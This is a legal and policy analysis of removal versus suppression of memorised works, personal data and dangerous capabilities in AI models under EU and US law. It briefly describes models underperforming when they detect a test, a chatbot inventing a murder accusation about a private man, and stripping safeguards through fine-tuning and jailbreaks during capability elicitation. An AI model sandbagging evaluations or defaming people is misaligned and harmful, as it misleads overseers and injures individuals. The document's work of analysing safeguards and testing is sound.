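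*Like Company v. Google* is the first generative AI case at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has final authority to interpret the directives that the Munich judges applied. Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals and complains that Google's chatbot Gemini reproduced its articles. To answer questions about current events, Gemini fetches web pages and bases its reply on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The text a user sees may therefore come from a page Gemini has just fetched, in which case there is nothing in the weights to remove.

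Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026, summarised in the Court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026). He recommended that the Court decline to answer the two questions about training, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on these articles and because training is not an "online use" of press publications, the only kind of use the publishers' right covers. He added, for completeness, that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works. This is more favourable to developers than the Munich court's view that the exception does not apply at all if they cannot prevent memorisation.

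The full text of *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses the trained model in this hypothetical part, under a heading that says training involves acts of reproduction and before the discussion of whether the exception permits them. Szpunar cautions that on the hypothetical matters he sometimes expresses "a provisional view only" and may refine it in later cases. An advocate general's opinion does not bind the Court. If the judges follow his advice about which questions to answer, their ruling will not settle whether a set of weights can be a copy, which would have to be decided in another case, possibly an appeal from Munich.

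His advice on outputs is firmer. A chatbot is free to repeat the facts in an article, but it may infringe if it recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that the reader no longer needs the original, or if it got the text by circumventing a paywall. The provider is responsible when such use is inherent in its business model, or when it has not taken adequate measures to counter it credibly and effectively. This standard applies to outputs, and a filter that works is the sort of measure it calls for. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* describes the opinion as a signal to developers to prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. This is sensible for retrieved text, since removal from the weights would not help the publisher at all.

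The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar approach to text that does come from training. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Most of its copyright chapter covers how developers collect data. For instance, they should respect a website's instructions not to copy its pages. For outputs, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop their models from reproducing protected training material in an infringing way. They also agree to forbid infringing uses in their terms of service or, for an open-source model, to warn users against them in the documentation. These commitments apply whether the developer builds its own product or supplies the model to another company.

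Under the chapter, a developer could meet the commitment on safeguards by either removing a work from the model or suppressing it in the outputs. The chapter does not call for measuring what a model has memorised. The difference between removal and suppression matters for an open-weight model, because once someone strips out the safeguards, only a warning in the documentation restrains them.

Signing the code doesn't protect a developer from a copyright claim. Suno argued in Munich that compliance with the AI Act justified its conduct, and the judges replied that the Act and copyright law are separate. They cited the code's statement that adherence to it "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". A developer in Germany can therefore follow everything in the code about outputs and still infringe copyright through what its model's weights contain.

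### Does it matter how easily a work comes out?

American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of a work it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will treat a model as a copy only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, disclosed in the article that he formerly represented defendants in some of the main cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and stated that he was not working for any clients as of July 2026.

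The Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is "fixed", meaning that its embodiment is stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it for more than a brief moment. A hard disk full of weights is certainly a material object, but it is hard to say whether a novel is fixed in it when the same weights may yield a page of the novel on one attempt and something new on the next. Lemley and Cooper compare models to compressed photographs and Microsoft Word. A compressed photograph is a copy although it has lost detail, and it opens the same way every time. Word can produce the full text of *Hamlet*, but nobody would call it a copy of the play, because the user would have to type every word. A model lies somewhere between the two, depending on how much the user has to put in and how often the work comes out.

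The test gives three kinds of result for individual books. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* the same way each time, so a court would probably find a copy in the model. It does not reproduce *Sandman Slim* after thousands of attempts, so it probably contains no copy of that book. For some works, a user needs hundreds or thousands of attempts to get a substantial part. Lemley and Cooper think these are probably not copies in the legal sense, although a computer scientist would rightly call them memorised. They argue that if 999 of 1,000 attempts produce other text, nobody would claim that the model already contained those 999 texts, and it is awkward to treat the thousandth differently. They concede that it may deserve different treatment, since the model gives the memorised text a far higher probability than any of the others.

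This leaves intact Cooper and Grimmelmann's distinction between what a model has memorised and what a user can extract. Lemley and Cooper separate the scientific question from the legal one, and expect the effort of extraction to matter legally. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues go further in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), arguing that existing extraction experiments do not necessarily show whether a model contains a copy. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, has taken the position that anything the weights contain is a fixed copy because the weights themselves are fixed, though Lemley and Cooper note that it cited no case for this.

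A developer who expects courts to adopt the functional test has a reason to make extraction harder. Suppose a model gives a passage from a novel on half of all attempts, so a user needs two attempts on average to get it. If the developer trains the model until the probability falls to 0.1%, the average rises to 1,000. By Lemley and Cooper's reasoning, the passage has gone from probably being a copy to probably not being one, although the developer has removed nothing in any strict sense. However, a Munich court ruled against Suno even though extraction took up to 176 attempts.

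The suppression would still have to be fairly thorough. Some methods of generating text search for the most probable continuation instead of picking at random. If the passage remains the most likely continuation, even at a probability of 0.1%, such a search can return it on the first attempt, so the developer has to make it less likely than the alternatives. Near-exact copies count too, and a model trained not to give the exact words may give the same page with different punctuation.

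An output filter fits the test less well because it leaves the model unchanged. Lemley and Cooper suggest, however, that a court might disregard a book in the weights if the guardrails on the finished product make it very hard to extract. Their argument extends the rule that copyright law disregards trivial copying. Judges decide what is trivial partly by how observable the copied work is, so a film might not infringe by showing a whole painting out of focus in the background. No court has yet applied the rule to a model's weights in this way. Lemley and Cooper cite an empirical study of the case law by Silbey and Zyontz, which found that defendants who argue that their copying was trivial usually lose.

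Even if the model contains a copy that is more than trivial, a court could find that the copy is fair use. Lemley and Cooper think this is more likely when the copy stays latent and affects only how the model writes other things. So under the American law they describe, the difficulty of extracting a work helps a developer when a court decides whether the model contains a copy, whether that copy is trivial, and whether it is fair use. Removing the work would also help on all three questions, but at much greater expense.

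The reward for suppression is smallest for open-weight models. If the weights contain a copy, each download makes another one, and the developer cannot point to a dependable filter. Lemley and Cooper consider the heavier burden on open models bad policy, since the way a model is distributed is no reason to think it more problematic. But the distinction between open and closed models makes some sense for a publisher worried about copies circulating inside downloadable models.

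Fine-tuning raises a harder problem for the test, because researchers have found that further training can bring back memorised books that a model would not otherwise output. Lemley and Cooper note that this changes the model, so its weights are no longer the ones the public uses. If courts ignored text recovered this way, a developer could satisfy the test with a method that only hides the book and that a little more training would undo. If courts counted it, the test would come much closer to requiring removal. Lemley and Cooper do not settle which courts should do, but they would prefer a law that considered only whether a model generates infringing outputs.

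One reason for caution about suppression is that the result of their test can change. Whether a model contains a copy depends partly on the state of extraction research, and each new method has tended to reveal more memorised text than the last. A developer may suppress a novel well enough to defeat every technique known this year and then face a claimant with a better one. The risk is greatest for weights the public can already download, because the developer cannot recall them to add further safeguards.

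## What must a developer do when someone asks for their data to be erased?

Unlike copyright, data protection law gives rights to the people a text is about. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, people can ask an organisation to erase or correct the information it holds about them. The word "erase" suggests removal rather than suppression. The duty is clear for a language model's stored training data and less clear for its outputs, but European regulators disagree about how it applies to the weights.

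### The rights to erasure and correction

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Article 17 lets people have such data erased "without undue delay" on several grounds, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or has used it unlawfully, or when the person has withdrawn consent. Exceptions protect freedom of expression and legal claims, among other things. Article 16 adds a right to have inaccurate data corrected. An organisation normally has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

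Developers who scrape the web cannot ask everyone for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis. The developer must have a lawful purpose and a real need for the data, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. Those people can object, and the developer must then stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A successful objection also gives them grounds to have their data erased.

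Suppose a chatbot tells strangers a nurse's home address. The developer scraped the address from an old forum, and the nurse has a valid ground for erasure.

### The stored dataset

The copy of the forum page in the training set is plainly personal data, so the developer has to delete her address from it, but finding it is difficult. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a similar request, though for access rather than erasure. In June 2023, someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data that it had used to train any model. OpenAI eventually explained that its training data was not organised by person and had no index like a search engine's. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of the person. It searched for the complainant's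 email address and found nothing.

The complainant also objected to the use of their data for training. OpenAI promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. It did not promise to change the weights of existing models. The complainant did not respond further, and the regulator recorded the case as resolved in May 2025, almost two years after the original request.

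A developer that trains new models regularly can leave the nurse's data out of the next one with little extra work, provided it can find that data. She may still have to wait months for the new model, and the current model may stay in use after the new one is released.

### Hamburg: the weights hold no personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, argued in July 2024 that the weights do not concern the nurse. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), explains that the name "Mia Müller" reaches a model as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model stores only numbers for how these fragments relate, for instance that "ller" often follows "Mü". European judges have treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The authority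 considers that neither the fragments nor the learned relations between them do this.

Researchers have nevertheless extracted personal information from models. The HmbBfDI doubts that this changes the legal position, because data counts as personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. It mentions an experiment in which the queries cost only $200, but objects that this figure leaves out the researchers' expertise and time, and the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. Bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany.

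If this is right, the nurse's rights cover what users type into the chatbot and what it outputs, but not the model. A company can also lawfully use a model that another company trained unlawfully. Hamburg still advises organisations to install filters against data extraction. A developer that follows the paper therefore has good reason to suppress her address, but once it has cleaned up the dataset, it has no further duty to remove the address from the model.

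The argument about tokens would also exempt a text file containing the nurse's name and address, since individual letters don't identify anyone either, yet that file is clearly personal data. The test is whether the parts together can reproduce the information, as they can for *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B. The argument about effort is better, since most private people appear in training data far less often than that novel does. But a stalker can check an address by going there, without needing nine terabytes of training data.

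According to the HmbBfDI, the Danish authority took a similar view to Hamburg's in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report and reasoning that neither contains the data behind it. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) called Hamburg's finding controversial. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) disagrees with the finding, arguing that some models do store personal data and noting that larger models memorise more of it.

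### The European Data Protection Board's test

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that AI models are not always anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though those numbers look nothing like the original text. A model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, for example, can never count as anonymous. Regulators should decide case by case whether other models do.

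A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- the likelihood that someone would obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are likely depends on the training data, how the model is released, what other information an attacker might have, how much time and money the attack would take, and the available technology. Regulators must also consider possible leaks or unintended uses of the model. The Board gives no numerical threshold.

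The result can therefore differ for the same weights. Regulators may demand less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one that anybody can download. A model can also fail because of a single person, so it would not help the developer to show that the model has memorised hardly anything about most people.

A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to provide the evidence. Regulators should look at how it chose its data sources, whether it filtered out personal data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. They should also examine its tests, although passing a test against known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks. If the developer's documents do not support the claim, regulators can find that it has breached its duty to demonstrate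 compliance.

An output filter helps a developer meet only half of this test. The EDPB accepts that such filters can make users less likely to obtain personal data through queries, but notes that they may do nothing to prevent extraction by someone with direct access to the model. Regulators must consider that access even if the public can reach the model only through a chatbot. The test therefore applies to the model itself, and it is stricter than the one Lemley and Cooper expect in American copyright law. If the nurse's address appears once in a thousand attempts, a copyright court might say that the model contains no copy, but a data protection regulator would ask whether anyone is reasonably likely to make that many attempts, which a simple program can do overnight.

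But the test determines only whether the GDPR applies to the model. If it does, the developer still needs a legal basis for using the data, and suppression can help establish one. The Board lists measures that may tip the balance of interests in the developer's favour, including output filters and training techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", but adds that they do not replace anything the GDPR already requires. The developer could therefore cite a filter to justify processing people's data in general, but once the nurse has a valid ground for erasure, the filter does not obviously satisfy her request.

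The opinion also gives developers a reason to actually remove personal data. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's later operation, and the original breach should not affect that operation. Regulators can still punish the breach. If the personal data remains, they can order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset, or even the model, provided the order is proportionate. They may consider whether retraining would solve the problem and whether the developer could afford it.

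### How much erasure is enough?

The Board does not specify how thoroughly a developer must erase one person's data from a model's weights. In *Forget Me Not?* (Columbia Science and Technology Law Review, 2026), Hutson, Whitney and Conrad find no definitive guidance from regulators on this either. They rank the available methods and find that more certain erasure costs more.

| Method | What the developer does | Assurance that the data is gone | Cost |
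|---|---|---|---|
| Structural removal | Retrains the model, or a separate part of it, without the data | Strongest: ideally, no test can distinguish the result from a model that never had the data | Highest, and rises with the size of the model |
| Approximate retraining | Adjusts the finished weights to reduce the data's influence | Partial: traces can remain | Moderate: in one experiment, about one hour on one graphics processor, against 184,000 processor-hours for the original training |
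| Output suppression | Adds refusal training, a system prompt or a filter | None: the data stays in the weights | Lowest: a new prompt or filter can reach every copy of the service within minutes |

A developer can plan ahead so that structural removal requires less retraining. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each part, and averages the models' predictions. When the nurse asks for erasure, the developer retrains only the small model that was trained on her address. But this method scales poorly to large language models. In one experiment with image models, retraining the model for a single part still took eight high-end graphics processors.

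Hutson and colleagues think a regulator who reads the right to erasure literally would accept only structural removal or a method with a comparable mathematical guarantee. A more pragmatic regulator might accept a reasonable effort with the best available unlearning method, unless the model then produced the nurse's exact address. Hutson and colleagues recommend combining thorough removal for legally significant requests with filters for everyday protection. Developers could also handle requests in batches whenever they retrain, though it is unclear whether erasure after several months would count as "without undue delay".

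Approximate methods can create a new privacy problem, because someone who compares a model's predictions before and after unlearning can sometimes work out whose data the developer tried to remove. Carrying out the nurse's request could therefore reveal that her data was in the training set.

In 2025 Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, asked companies, researchers and others how they deal with erasure requests. The BfDI's *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025) started from the premise that developers generally cannot anonymise a model reliably. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, presented the results from 30 submissions, more than half of them from business. On people's rights, 76% favoured measures on inputs and outputs, and only 4% considered machine unlearning usable. Some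 said that filters treat the symptoms but are the only practical option at present. These responses are opinions with no legal force, but they suggest that the organisations concerned have largely settled on suppression while the law remains unclear. If regulators come to treat this practice as reasonable, they will follow the pattern Edelman described among American judges and employers.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to include a similar compromise for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that gets into a training set or model despite the developer's precautions. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, effectively protect it from being used to produce outputs or disclosed to others. This would usually permit suppression in large models, because removing data from them usually takes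 disproportionate effort. A developer that had planned ahead to make removal easy would find it harder to claim the exemption than one that had not.

### False statements in the outputs

The regulators agree that a chatbot's outputs can contain personal data, and that people have rights over that data. Complaints by noyb, a privacy group in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, test what those rights require when an output is false.

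The first complaint, in April 2024, concerned Schrems himself, as he confirmed to Fortune (2024). ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for him, and he asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. OpenAI replied that it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but could not block the date without blocking everything else about him. It also could not correct the date. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) quotes the company's explanation that "factual accuracy in large language models remains an area of active research".

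This case is difficult to resolve through suppression, even with a perfect filter, because Article 16 entitles Schrems to accurate data and a filter can only withhold an answer. Blocking his name altogether would also withhold true information about a public figure. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator tried to reach a settlement and later passed the case to its Irish counterpart, which had not decided it by late 2025.

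The second, more serious complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* recounts that when he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT had invented the story, but it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator that OpenAI had breached the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

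By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web when users asked about people, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. OpenAI pointed to this improvement in a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Dawn (2025) reported that noyb was not satisfied because it believed the false information was still in the system. noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. Ireland took over this case too, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026.

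Removal may be of little use to Holmen. If no web page ever called him a murderer, the training data contains no false record to delete, and a model retrained without his real details might generate a different false accusation. The fine-tuning that noyb requests would be suppression. In the nurse's case, the model learned her address from an identifiable page, so removal and suppression are both possible, and the legal question is which she can demand.

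### The precedent of the search engines

Developers who favour suppression can cite a 2014 ruling on search engines by the EU's Court of Justice. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, had complained that a Google search for his name still brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction to recover his debts. The court held that Google could be required to remove the links from the results for his name, even though the newspaper could lawfully keep the notices online.

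*Google v. CNIL* (2019) concerned how widely Google had to hide such links. The French regulator, the CNIL, had fined it €100,000 for removing them only from European versions of its search engine. The judges held that EU law does not require removal worldwide. Google had to remove the links from the versions for all EU member states and, if necessary, take further measures to prevent or at least "seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching them through a search for the person's name. National regulators could still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

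Google therefore met its duty even though the pages stayed online, users outside Europe could still find them by name, and Europeans could find them with other search terms. The developer could argue by analogy that a filter that reliably withholds the nurse's address is all the law requires. The main harm in the search cases was that anyone could type in a name and get a profile of that person, and a chatbot creates much the same risk.

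But the pages Google linked to belonged to publishers, who had their own right to keep them online. An AI developer controls both the filter and the weights, and newspapers' freedom to publish doesn't depend on the developer's model retaining the nurse's address. Google also ran the only service that produced its search results, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it.

Whether the analogy holds may depend on a technical question that the BfDI raised in its consultation. If some of a model's weights encode the nurse's address, does the developer process her personal data every time a prompt runs through those weights, even when a user asks for a soup recipe? If so, a filter cannot end the processing, and only removal will satisfy a valid objection. If the law counts only outputs that concern her, a good filter may be enough.

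### Orders to delete the whole model

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to destroy models. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC ordered the company to delete those photos and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. A year later the FTC made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms derived from data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

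The purpose is to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have used. Hutson and colleagues cite a 2019 dissent by Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, who objected that a settlement over children's privacy on YouTube let Google keep the extra value its algorithms had gained from unlawfully collected data. A filter might address the nurse's concern by keeping strangers from learning her address, but it does not take away what a company has gained from the data.

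Suppression is no defence against an order of this kind. Everalbum could not have saved its models by showing that they never revealed a photo, because the violation was in how the company had obtained and kept the photos. The EDPB would let a developer in a similar position keep using its model if it could prove that no personal data remained, and Hamburg would not require that proof from another company using the model. The FTC's remedy removes any doubt about what the weights still contain and gives companies a strong reason to collect data lawfully.

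The remedy is also too severe for most individual requests. Hutson and colleagues consider it disproportionate to delete a large model because a tiny part of its training data was unlawful, and would match the remedy to the seriousness of the violation. European regulators must also consider proportionality. Neither they nor the FTC is likely to order a developer to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars because it has memorised one nurse's address.

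## What do AI safety laws measure?

Safety laws deal with what somebody could do with a model, such as follow its instructions for growing a dangerous virus, whereas copyright and data protection law deal with particular works or personal data that the model may contain. The virus instructions need not appear in the training data, because a capable model may be able to work them out from general biology. Lawmakers therefore can't just order a developer to delete a document, and have to decide what the developer must show instead.

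AI safety laws measure different things. The table gives the likely result under each kind of rule for a model that contains the knowledge needed to grow the virus but has refusal training and an output filter to hide it.

| What the developer must show | Result for a model that hides the knowledge | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| The system's outputs are acceptable | Passes while the safeguards hold | China's rules on generated content |
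| The safeguards are reasonable | Passes if they are good enough | The EU ban on "nudification" apps |
| The model lacks the capability | Fails if testers can bring the knowledge out | The capability tests in the EU's code of practice |
| The developer published a procedure and followed it | Depends on what the developer promised | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |

None of these laws unconditionally requires a developer to show that a capability is absent. The EU's code comes closest because its tests measure capability directly, but it lets the developer respond to a bad result with safeguards.

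### Tests that look behind the safeguards

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those advanced enough to cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must assess and mitigate the risks. The safety chapter of the code of practice sets out one way to do so, but developers that don't sign the code may comply by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties, for instance by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

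Signatories must examine four risks for every such model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the loss of human control over the model. The rules for testing are in the chapter's appendices, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They centre on "model elicitation", which means systematically bringing out everything a model can probably be made to do. Developers must use state-of-the-art techniques, such as fine-tuning, and their efforts must at least match those of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also guard against models that perform worse when they detect a test.

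Testers should have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough engineering support to find refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". In the virus example, they would switch off the filter, use a version without refusal training if one exists, and fine-tune the model to answer virology questions as well as it can. A developer therefore gains nothing in this test if it has only taught its model to decline.

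The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this standard with the practice of eight developers, including Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud. The reported methods include giving a model more computation per task and counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The second method makes suppressed skills easier to detect. If a skill has a 20% chance of surfacing in each independent attempt, a single attempt will miss it 80% of the time, but five attempts will miss it only 33% of the time.

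Elicitation doesn't fully test whether knowledge has been removed, because fine-tuning can teach a model something new as well as revive something it already knew. The code counts the resulting capability either way. A relearning test would separate the two by comparing the model with one that never had the knowledge. The code doesn't require this comparison, which makes sense for its purpose, since a terrorist could use the model's instructions in either case. But a developer that has removed the knowledge gets no credit if outsiders can easily put it back.

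### What the developer may do with a bad result

A developer that finds a dangerous skill in its model does not have to remove it. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), each signatory defines its own risk tiers, based on measurable capabilities, and plans safeguards for each. It can release a model that reaches a high tier once it judges the remaining risk acceptable, but it must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something or users get around the safeguards. Its report to the EU's AI Office must compare the risk with the safeguards in place against the risk from the fully elicited model, so the AI Office can see how much of the safety case depends on suppression.

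The code's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, filtering outputs, refusal training and restricting who can use the model. It does not rank them or mention unlearning. The capability test therefore exposes a hidden skill, but the developer gets credit in the release decision for hiding it well.

In the earlier cost model, a signatory's model is nearly certain to be probed, and the tests are designed to make the probe succeed. A successful probe leads to more work rather than a sanction. The developer must test its safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round them) and fine-tuning attacks, in more depth the more it relies on them. It must also document the safeguards' limits and keep watching for misuse after release. This work adds to the cost of suppression, which was 1 million in the earlier illustration, against 20 million for removal. If the risk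 of an output failure is the same either way, the extra work would have to cost more than 19 million before removal became cheaper. For a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, the code will therefore usually reward suppression, provided the developer does it thoroughly.

Removal has some value here, because a model that stays below a tier does not need that tier's safeguards. The code also reduces some duties, including outside testing, for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one already judged safe, but removal alone usually does not qualify a model for this. The new model must score no higher than the old one on both general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. A developer that removes virology knowledge from a much more capable model therefore still faces the full assessment.

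The developer sets the tiers and runs the tests itself, and it has an obvious interest in a low score. The code also requires independent evaluators, but a developer that searches early and finds nobody qualified can go ahead without them if it allows for the added uncertainty. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, the experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter said they wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. If there are too few inspectors, a test that is demanding on paper may work much like the compliance programmes that American courts accepted without examining them.

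### Models that anyone can download

The code makes it much harder to rely on suppression when a developer releases the weights. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, and the developer must take its release strategy into account. Anyone who downloads the model can drop the filter and train away the refusals, so suppression that meets the standard may cost more than removal, or be impossible. The developer can instead keep the capability out of the model, or not release the weights. Of the safety rules considered here, these give developers the strongest reason to remove a capability, although the code does not forbid open-weight releases.

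The code's security rules partly discourage suppression, because signatories must protect a model's weights from theft and a suppressed skill is still in those weights. But the European Commission's text exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model, presumably because a thief would gain little. When one company openly releases a powerful model, companies with less capable models can therefore suppress a skill without having to guard the weights that contain it, though their other safety duties remain.

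### Where unlearning could help with the AI Act

In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) searched the AI Act for duties that unlearning might help a developer meet. They count only methods that change a model's weights as unlearning, which excludes filters. They found six uses: improving accuracy, reducing bias, protecting confidential training data, undoing deliberate tampering with training data, preventing other harmful outputs, and complying with copyright law.

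Unlearning is most suitable when nobody needs proof that the data is gone from the model. For example, a hospital's diagnostic system may have learned from some mislabelled scans. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so if unlearning the bad labels makes the diagnoses accurate enough, it doesn't matter whether traces of them remain in the weights. The main difficulty is finding the mislabelled scans.

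Unlearning faces more serious obstacles in other areas. It can only remove the influence of training data, so it cannot correct a bias that arose because the data left out some group. Current methods mostly fail against tampered data. Training with differential privacy protects confidential records better than unlearning does, but a company that starts from someone else's finished model cannot use it. If a developer trained on a work whose owner had opted out of text and data mining, Marino and colleagues assume that unlearning does not cure the violation, because the violation happened during training.

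Systemic risk is the hardest case, because a developer cannot easily list the data that gives a model the general ability to design a toxin, and removing enough of it can make the model less useful in medicine or chemistry. Marino and colleagues conclude that formal guarantees are difficult, if not impossible, in this area. They took their list of systemic risks from the first draft of the code, which included large-scale discrimination. The final code does not include discrimination among the four risks that every signatory must examine, so the argument for unlearning bias in general-purpose models is now weaker than they suggest.

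They would judge unlearning mainly by whether it fixes the behaviour the developer wants to change. This works for the diagnostic system but is risky in the virus case. If testers only question the unlearned model, a method that hides the answers gets a perfect score, and the code's testers might recover those answers by fine-tuning. The developer would then have paid for unlearning and still need the safeguards.

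### The ban on nudification apps

On 2 December 2026, the EU began applying a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of the person in sexual activity, as well as child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

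The text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. A company may not offer a system in the EU if making such material is its intended purpose. A filter that catches some of the requests would not rescue an app marketed for undressing strangers. The law treats general image generators differently. It prohibits offering one only if both of these conditions hold:

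- The prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

The first condition is about what the system can readily do, and the second is about the measures its provider has taken. The ban applies only if both hold, so a provider can comply either by making the system unable to produce the images or by installing good enough safeguards. The regulation's preamble adds that the ban should not stop anyone from developing the underlying technical capability. Its examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training and filters, again without ranking them.

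Suppression is the obvious choice for most providers because removal would be expensive and probably too broad. A generator that can draw nude figures and edit photographs of faces may be able to combine the two even if it was never trained on fake nudes. Removing its ability to draw nudity altogether would also prevent lawful uses such as nude art and medical illustration. As in the cost model, large fines do not change this choice, but they give the provider a reason to buy a better filter. Safeguards must keep up with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material, or sufficiently reduce the chance of it, even when users try foreseeable ways around them.

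Bogen and colleagues single out child sexual abuse material in training data as an area where removal may be necessary, though not sufficient, because the data itself is illegal. Filtering the model's outputs does not change the data's legal status.

The ban is least clear for open-weight image models because the regulation does not define "significant technical modification". The term may or may not cover deleting one line of code to disable a safety filter, or fine-tuning the model for an hour. If fine-tuning counts, a developer can release a model that refuses such requests and not be responsible for what others train it to do. Anyone who then offers the altered model as a nudification app breaks the ban, as does anyone who uses it for that purpose in a professional capacity. But these people may be anonymous or outside Europe, while the original developer is easy to find. The preamble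 also says that corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, and mentions open-source releases. This favours open-weight developers, who cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, even though suppression is weakest in these releases.

In *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues want the rules to also cover the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. The 50 include members whose names appeared on pages advertising the tools, and only eight had manipulated images online at the time. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).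 The final guidelines could settle how much modification counts as significant.

### Publishing a plan and following it

The two American state laws mainly regulate process and disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act was amended to bring it closer to California's law and takes much the same approach. Neither law sets a limit on a model's dangerous capabilities or requires developers to prefer removal to suppression.

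What these laws reward therefore depends on what a developer commits to in writing. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, has published an example framework that draws on the EU's code and AI Act and includes state-of-the-art elicitation and safety margins. A developer that adopted it would be committing to look for hidden skills, and could breach state law by failing to do so. Another developer might promise only to check that its finished product refuses dangerous requests, which it could do with refusal training alone.

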